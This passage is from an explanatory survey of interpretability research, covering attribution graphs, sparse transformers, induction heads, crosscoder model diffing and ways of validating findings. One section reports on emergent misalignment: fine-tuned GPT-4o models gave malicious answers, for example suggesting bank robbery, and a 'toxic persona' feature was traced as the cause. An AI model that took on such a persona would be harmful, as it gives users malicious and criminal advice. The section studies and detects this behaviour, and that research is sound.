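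### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The largest gap concerns attention. The method copies the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. For example, when a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" later repeats "Aunt", attention heads called induction heads, which find what followed a word the last time it occurred, copy "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the option marked B without showing how the model determined that 1945 was right.

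Error terms are another gap, because nobody can say what they represent. When the model refused a request for malicious code, the request's spelling was scrambled and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, which matters because the model sometimes answers a question only after something has switched off the features that make it say it can't.

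Labelling features introduces further errors. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all of 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", but found only narrower features that covered some of them. In the addition study, they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which isn't possible for most topics. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text. For instance, they had taken the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5.

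### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a network that is easier to analyse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

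For each of 20 simple tasks, the team at OpenAI looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task well with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

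One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer is active for both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Every number in this process can be traced, which is not possible with any attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

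Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. One open bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, so it correctly writes one. But two open brackets among 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the model writes one when it should write two. From the algorithm alone, the researchers predicted two errors that nobody had been looking for, and the model made both. It wrote too few brackets after long lists, and too many when an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list raised the average. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

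Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, and working each one out took about a day. The bracket circuit is also less isolated than it looks in the diagram, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in dense models.

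Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match the best systems. For this reason, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

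### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition takes an existing dense network and divides its weights, not its activations. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Given an activation $x$, each part measures how far $x$ extends along the direction $V_c$ and outputs the direction $U_c$ scaled by that amount. If $x$ is perpendicular to $V_c$, the output is zero, so removing the part would have no effect on that input. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

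A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs rules for choosing. The parts should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary on any one input. Removing any combination of the unnecessary parts should leave the output unchanged. This last rule prevents parts from being counted as unnecessary just because they cancel each other out. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to a score. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score by 5, so the network was relying on both.

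The first version of the method, from January 2025, needed as much memory for each component as for the whole network. A second version, from June 2025, used the simple parts described above and checked the last rule by removing random amounts of random parts. Both recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random removals with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. This search targets removals that expose cancelling pairs, which random trials might rarely find.

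Researchers applied the new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and split less often into narrow variants. The parts also covered attention, which attribution graphs take as given. Many extended over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have split up a single operation. One pair of parts, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

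Since the parts are made of the model's own weights, a researcher can change the algorithm by editing those weights directly. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. A transcoder can't be used to edit the model this directly, because its features imitate the network's computation with weights that the network does not contain.

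## How internal structure forms in training and differs between models

Researchers found most of the algorithms described so far in fully trained networks. To learn when the parts of these algorithms formed, and whether another training run would have produced them, researchers compare checkpoints of one network, the same model before and after further training, or independently trained networks.

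### Induction heads

Induction heads, which copied "Sally" after "Aunt" in an earlier example, continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text, they make B more likely when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how such heads form in 34 transformers. One of their examples is the name "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the text reaches "urs" for the second time, two heads in different layers work together to predict "leys":

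1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the residual stream. The stream at the first "leys" therefore records that the token before it was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head computes a query that matches any position where the previous token was "urs". It finds the first "leys", copies it and raises its score.

These steps work for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence and makes that token a more likely prediction. A one-layer model can't form this circuit because the second head needs the output of the first, which has to be in an earlier layer.

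Induction heads could explain part of in-context learning, which here means that models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. The researchers measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, where the loss is $-\ln p$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4, and it then stayed at that level. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$.

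Induction heads formed during the same period of training, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump. Predictions of single words also changed as one would expect. Models became better at predicting "leys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Something else could have caused both changes. For example, the network might have learned at this point to combine information across layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key $k_j$ could include part of the key for the previous token:

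$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $s$ to a value between 0 and 1 separately for each head. The key at "leys" can now include information about "urs" without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The experiment changed when the heads could form, which also changed when in-context learning appeared. Removing a head from a trained model shows only that the trained model depends on it.

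The researchers also removed heads from small trained models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not do this with their largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so changes that happen at the same time are weaker evidence there. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and only correlational in large models.

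### What later work found

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the training of a two-layer toy model with 19 trainable parameters. Three of them grew large and together formed an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed slightly faster, so it did not need the other 16 to change.

In another two-layer model, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) again found a sudden drop in loss when the circuit formed. In the finished model, cutting the first layer's direct path to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although that path had helped at earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that many of the heads in this study developed gradually and that their contributions added up, so a sudden change in the whole network need not mean that any single part changed suddenly.

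The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has held up less well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Removing the strongest head clearly reduced copying from context in three of them but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer often reduced copying as much or more. In the smallest model, copying fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

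The answer also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Many people use the term for few-shot learning, where the model has to continue a pattern from several examples in the prompt, such as singular words with their plurals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads, called function vector heads, that matter for such tasks but do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the two kinds as distinct but correlated. According to Barez and colleagues, some heads start as induction heads and later turn into function vector heads, which come to dominate few-shot learning. Examining only the finished model would not reveal this change.

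*What Survives the Reset* (2026) tested what an early induction circuit contributes to further training. It gave a language model a short first round of training, then compared its progress in the main training with that of a model starting from random weights. After 10 million words, the first model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 45% lower. Copying only the induction circuit into a model with random weights recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, the first model's advantage had shrunk to 1%, because the other model had learned the same things from the data.

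### Sudden changes in training

Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers measure it. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A graph of fully correct answers would seem to show a sudden new ability, even though the model improved steadily at each digit. Schaeffer and colleagues made this criticism in 2023. Barez and colleagues accept it for some cases but point out that researchers have also found sharp transitions, including the jump in in-context learning, in smooth measures such as loss.

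Developmental interpretability tries to understand a network by studying how its structure forms. Researchers have found that features for particular tokens tend to appear before abstract ones. In models trained to fill in missing words, attention heads that follow grammatical relations form just before the models improve on a grammar test, and suppressing those heads delays the improvement. Researchers also restart training several times from the same checkpoint, changing only the random order of the data. Restarts from early checkpoints can lead to quite different solutions, while later ones tend to produce closely related solutions. This shows roughly when the outcome of training becomes settled.

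In-context learning also depends on the training data. In experiments with artificial sequences, it emerged only if items came in clusters and many of them were rare overall, and it could disappear later in training while the loss was still falling.

Some researchers track a measure of a network's effective complexity that comes from a mathematical theory of learning. Tracking it for each attention head in a two-layer transformer revealed a circuit that had not been described before, which handles common combinations of tokens, even when they aren't adjacent. But most of this evidence is retrospective, because researchers usually analyse the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints, as they did with the network that learned modular addition. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the measure to predict a transition.

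### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Researchers use model diffing to look for the features or circuits that fine-tuning changed. In the simplest version, they run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and examine the difference directly or with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

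Anthropic researchers proposed the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. It is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each entry $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ for a given text but a separate direction for each model. Leaving out constants, the crosscoder rebuilds the two activations as

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

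If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length of zero and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ does not, the entry seems to represent something that only the chat model has.

That conclusion is often wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and found two ways the original sparsity penalty makes shared features look new.

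As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers every strength and can reduce a weak one to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, it subtracts 0.5, so a feature with a strength of 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model seems to be missing from the base model, although it is only weak there.

The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one entry or two. If the concept has a strength of 5 in the chat model and 3 in the base model, the penalty is $8\lambda$ for one shared entry and $5\lambda + 3\lambda = 8\lambda$ for two separate entries. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

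To detect these errors, the researchers measured how much each entry's chat direction helped reconstruct the base model's activations. If it helped as much as it did for the chat model, the concept was in both models. Most of the 3,176 entries that the original crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with Batch Top-k, which has no such penalty. Batch Top-k limits how many entries can be active, so using one shared entry for a concept instead of two leaves room for another. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the test, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several different reasons to refuse a request.

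The researchers also tested whether these entries affect what the model writes. They added the chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the entries that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Using every entry closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over whole responses, so the dictionary missed a good deal of what the chat model had learned.

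Even the corrected method can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active. It may also work poorly when the change is narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow changes by prioritizing directions that differ between the models. On ten test models, it beat methods based on SAEs but only matched methods that don't use them.

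### Bad advice and misaligned personas

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used model diffing to look for the cause.

They generated new training data in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each area had 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned models on this data and asked them 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted crime. Wrong answers in any area led to broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. Asked for ten ways to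 make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice.

The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. The fine-tuned models might have picked up a malicious attitude from the wording of the bad answers, which GPT-4o had written, but that would not explain the effect in o3-mini. A score for wrong answers contains almost no information about robbing banks, so the broader pattern probably came from something the model had already learned.

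To find it, Wang and colleagues used an SAE trained on GPT-4o's activations for some of its original training text. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after each fine-tuning and compared the average activation of the SAE's 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. Adding any of these ten made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

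The most powerful feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm. The researchers propose that the model learned to imitate many characters during its original training. Strengthening a bad character is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but that character also gives bad advice on other subjects. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the chains of thought of some of the reasoning models.

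Each dataset led to a different mixture of bad behaviours, however, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

The change in the toxic persona feature's strength separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also gave early warning when the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples. The feature was already clearly more active at 5% incorrect data, while misalignment appeared in their tests at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. These results are promising, but the researchers chose the feature because they already knew which behaviour to look for.

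Reversing the misalignment took little training. A model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But on a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good examples may therefore suppress the broad misalignment but leave more of the tendency to write insecure code.

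Later studies used stricter comparisons. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same area. Features for medicine, for instance, become stronger in both models, so they cancel out in the comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before training any misaligned model, which matters because a direction taken from an already misaligned model could be a by-product of the misalignment. It also uses random directions as a control.

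### Whether different networks become alike

These fine-tuned models all started from the same weights, so it is not surprising that they share features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared representation of reality.

Their measure compares neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, they find the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in model $a$ and do the same in model $b$. If $N^a_i$ and $N^b_i$ are the two sets of neighbours for input $i$, the score is the average share they have in common:

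$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^a_i \cap N^b_i|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had more similar internal representations. They then showed vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give 0.1 shared neighbours. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

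Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of the trend depends on the measure. Another popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. It tends to be higher for larger models even if they have nothing in common, because longer activation vectors produce more similarity by chance when the number of inputs is fixed. Deeper models are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually report the best pair of layers and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

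To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.4 into 0.14 when the threshold is 0.3. After it was applied, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and the shared-neighbours score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

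The agreement on neighbours may be less precise than it sounds. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among 1,024 images, the closest match to a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million pairs and kept $k$ at 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models of the same type remained stable as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone did not cause the fall. The score for images and text held up only when $k$ grew to 1% of the collection, or 150,000 neighbours. The researchers also found that the trend levels off for recent language models. The evidence so far supports agreement between vision and language models on broad categories, but not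 on finer detail.

Even with a perfect score, researchers could not simply copy a direction from one model to another. Rotating a model's activation space preserves which points are neighbours but changes the directions, so a "toxic persona" vector from one model could mean something else in the other. Researchers first need a map between the two spaces. In model stitching, they fit a simple map from a layer of one network to a later layer of another and check whether the combined network still works. In early experiments with image classifiers, layers nearer the input were more interchangeable than later ones. Crosscoders provide another kind of map. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains them on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and tests relevant features by steering.

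The same problem can arise within a single training run, because feature directions drift and a probe trained on one checkpoint works less well on another. Wang and colleagues could use one SAE for all their versions of GPT-4o because the fine-tuning was brief. They expect longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

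## How findings are checked and how much of a model they cover

The agreement between vision and language models looked weaker after researchers shuffled the captions and repeated the analysis. Shuffling is a control that shows what score a method gives when there is nothing to find. Controls and a few other checks apply to every kind of finding in interpretability, from probes to plain-English descriptions.

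### Checks that apply to every method

A good way to test an explanation is to use it to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, because a researcher can usually adjust an explanation to fit results she already has. OpenAI's team did this when it predicted two kinds of bracket errors from a circuit. A prediction is stronger evidence if it would probably be wrong without the explanation. Predicting that a model will get worse when certain attention heads are deleted is a weak test, since deleting almost anything makes a model worse. Exact predictions are riskier, and a fair account has to include the failed ones, such as the wrong last digit in one of the experiments on 36 + 59.

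A result also has to beat a baseline, the simplest method that might do just as well. Barez and colleagues say that many papers omit this comparison, and they suggest random directions, single neurons and ordinary probes as baselines. Some methods use a language model to describe activations in sentences. That model may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then guess what a model would make of it. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread. A good baseline for these methods is a second language model that sees only the original prompt. If its guesses are just as good, the descriptions are not evidence of anything beyond the prompt.

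Researchers can catch other errors by testing on new data and repeating training runs. The emotion probe's weakness appeared only when it was tested on ordinary documents, and many features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not reappear in a second training run. Selective reporting is harder for outsiders to detect, because a paper can include only examples where the method worked. Anthropic's estimate of how often its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight is useful because it includes the cases where they failed to.

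### Five ways to score one finding

Barez and colleagues propose judging findings on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Several of their measures start from the effect of one intervention. If $M$ is a score for the model's performance and $S$ is the set of components under study, the effect on an input $x$ is

$$s(S,x) = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced}).$$

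If a model normally gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, but only 0.3 after a researcher replaces the output of two heads with its average, the effect is 0.6. The network that adds modulo 113 is a good test case for the dimensions because researchers have measured much of it.

Attribution faithfulness is how closely the importance scores that a method assigns to components match the components' measured effects. Barez and colleagues measure the average error as well as the correlation, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but are ten times too high. Nanda and colleagues named five frequencies as important in the addition network, and removing any one of them raised the loss, which is evidence that the attribution is faithful.

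Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. In the addition network, the formula for the output scores accounted for 95% of their variance. A related measure, behavioural coverage, is the share of inputs on which the components have more than some minimum effect. It is useful because averages can mislead. An effect of 0.9 on a third of the inputs and none on the rest has the same average as an effect of 0.3 on all of them.

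A stable finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed or a new wording of the prompt. To test wording, Barez and colleagues compare the effects across paraphrases:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{mean}(s^2)}.$$

Effects of 2 and 2 give a consistency of 1, effects of 3 and 1 give 0.8, and effects of 2 and −2 give 0. A sum in the form "a b =" has no paraphrases, but researchers can test an explanation of how a network adds by training more networks to do it. Most of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained failed a strict test for circles, so the explanation may fit one network but not another.

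For causal validity, two of the measures are

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{whole model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{whole model})}.$$

When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten key directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from nearly 100% to about 0.5%. Necessity is therefore about 0.995. Sufficiency is about 1, because the network did slightly better with only the five frequencies.

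The remaining measure, specificity, is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. The addition network does only one thing, so its specificity is 1 whatever the components do. In a language model, specificity depends on the choice of controls. An effect of 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each of two controls gives a specificity of 0.75, but with 18 such controls it is 0.25.

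Human interpretability is how much an explanation helps people. If they can predict 55% of a model's answers without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation raises their accuracy by 25 percentage points. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation on weights and losses but not on readers, so it has no such score. Barez and colleagues warn that studies with people are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in the field where the model is used.

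They also concede that other measures would be reasonable and that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary. The explanation of the addition network scores well on most of these measures, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found evidence against one of its steps, the multiplication of waves by the attention heads. Measures based on the final output can also miss an error like this, because a different intermediate step may lead to the same output.

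### More than one circuit for the same network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether circuits are identifiable by training networks on simple logical functions and keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could match the activations.

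For example, suppose a network computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is "at least one is true, but not both". Another is "only the first is true, or only the second is". Suppose the network contains both routes, and its output is true if either route gives true. Each route is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the network still gives the right answer if either one is removed. A researcher who found only one route would get a perfect sufficiency score but miss half of the mechanism.

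The two routes have different intermediate values. When both inputs are true, the first route activates its units for "at least one" and "both", while the second activates none. Recording every unit would reveal both routes here, but nobody can compare all possible circuits this way in a large model.

The results of Méloux and colleagues undermine the inference that if a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour, it must be how the network produces it. The circuit may still be useful for prediction. When a network has two circuits that can each produce the behaviour, someone who knows one of them can correctly predict that the network will keep working if everything else is deleted.

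Barez and colleagues describe a related problem that Sutter and others found in 2025. Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for a function that translates a network's activations into the algorithm's variables. With a complicated enough function, they can match the algorithm to any network, even one with random weights. The function then performs the computation that they attribute to the network, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

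### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has a similar problem. Probes, SAEs, methods that highlight important parts of the input, and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

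Searching through many features makes false positives likely. If a meaningless feature has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 500 out of 10,000 will pass. A researcher could write a convincing paper about the best 20.

Thomas Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that features from random networks can score well on a popular measure even without such selection. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and had a language model describe the features. The descriptions scored about as well as those of features from trained transformers. One reason may be that a random network still processes real text. Every percent sign enters the network as the same embedding, and enough of that vector may remain after several random layers for an SAE to find a direction for percent signs. The label "percent signs" would then be correct, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned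 anything.

A high description score therefore cannot show that a dictionary captures learned computation. Comparing the scores of a trained and a random network is more informative than either score alone. Findings that rely on successful interventions are less vulnerable to this problem. For example, suppressing features in Claude changed the last digit of a correct sum, and a random network would not have produced the correct sum.

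Méloux and colleagues propose treating explanations like estimates in statistics, with a margin of error and explicit alternatives. In the spider example, one hypothesis is that the model goes from "webs" to "spider" to "eight", and an alternative is that "webs" and "legs" lead directly to "eight". Besides reporting that a swap worked, the researcher would report how much better the first hypothesis predicts the effects of interventions, and how much this advantage varies between prompts.

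### Measuring coverage

A finding can pass all of these tests and concern only a tiny part of the model. For methods that rebuild activations, such as SAEs, the simplest measure of coverage is reconstruction error, usually the share of the variance left unexplained. Another is the performance lost when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. If $L$ is the model's loss, then

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

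Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the reconstructed activations, and reaches 8.0 when the researcher sets the activations to zero. The reconstruction then recovers 5.7 of the 6.0 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 95%. Replacing the activations with their average does less damage, so the loss may rise only to 4.0. Against that baseline, the same reconstruction recovers 1.7 of 2.0 points, or 85%. Barez and colleagues allow either comparison, so a recovery figure means little unless the researcher states which one she used.

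Variance and loss can give different results because large activations are not always important. An explanation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could omit the J-space and still account for 90% of the variance, although the model needs the J-space for two-step questions. The average loss might not reveal the omission either if few words in the test text depend on two-step reasoning. Conversely, omitting a large activation would not reduce performance if later layers never used it.

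In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter measure. They studied small transformers whose task was to output the largest of several numbers. They used explanations of these transformers to prove a minimum level of accuracy, and examined each proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. A researcher can prove the accuracy without understanding the transformer by running every input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that means $64^4$ inputs, or about 17 million.

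If a researcher knows that the model works by attending most strongly to the largest number, she may be able to derive a guarantee for all 17 million inputs without testing each one. She could compare the attention scores for each pair of numbers, which takes only $64^2$ = 4,096 comparisons. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more accurate explanations gave stronger guarantees.

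A proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and the explanation leaves out ten small terms that could each change the lead by up to 0.6. Together they could reduce the lead by 6, so the proof fails. But if the terms vary independently, their sum will typically be below 2, and the model will almost always be right. Loss recovery could therefore be close to 100% even though the proof fails. Gross and colleagues identified this accumulation of small unexplained errors as a major obstacle.

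The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a model would do something rare but unacceptable, without requiring a proof. It aims to infer this from the algorithm the model has learned (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). If a behaviour occurs once in a billion prompts, a test with a million prompts has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to the model and use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate, even if they had never seen the failure.

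### The claim that neural networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that researchers had greatly underestimated how much of a network people can interpret. Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is called a "pole". From preliminary audits of the model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He credits the difference to better tools and newer models.

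His most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image classifier from the early research on circuits. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but their neurons did not combine unrelated things. This counts against the idea that InceptionV1's neurons combined unrelated things because it had too few of them, since the smallest versions should then have had the most neurons of this kind.

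One of the most famous mixed neurons in that network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share. A researcher could test this by showing the network V shapes with no cat or car, and cats and cars with the V removed.

He explains most of the other apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs during training that extend its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. But people can find a link between almost any two things, so the explanation needs a control. Researchers could ask judges who don't know the hypothesis to rate how related the jobs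 are in real pairs from one neuron and random pairs from different neurons. If the judges rated the random pairs as related nearly as often, their ratings of the real pairs would be little evidence for the explanation.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations he includes. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

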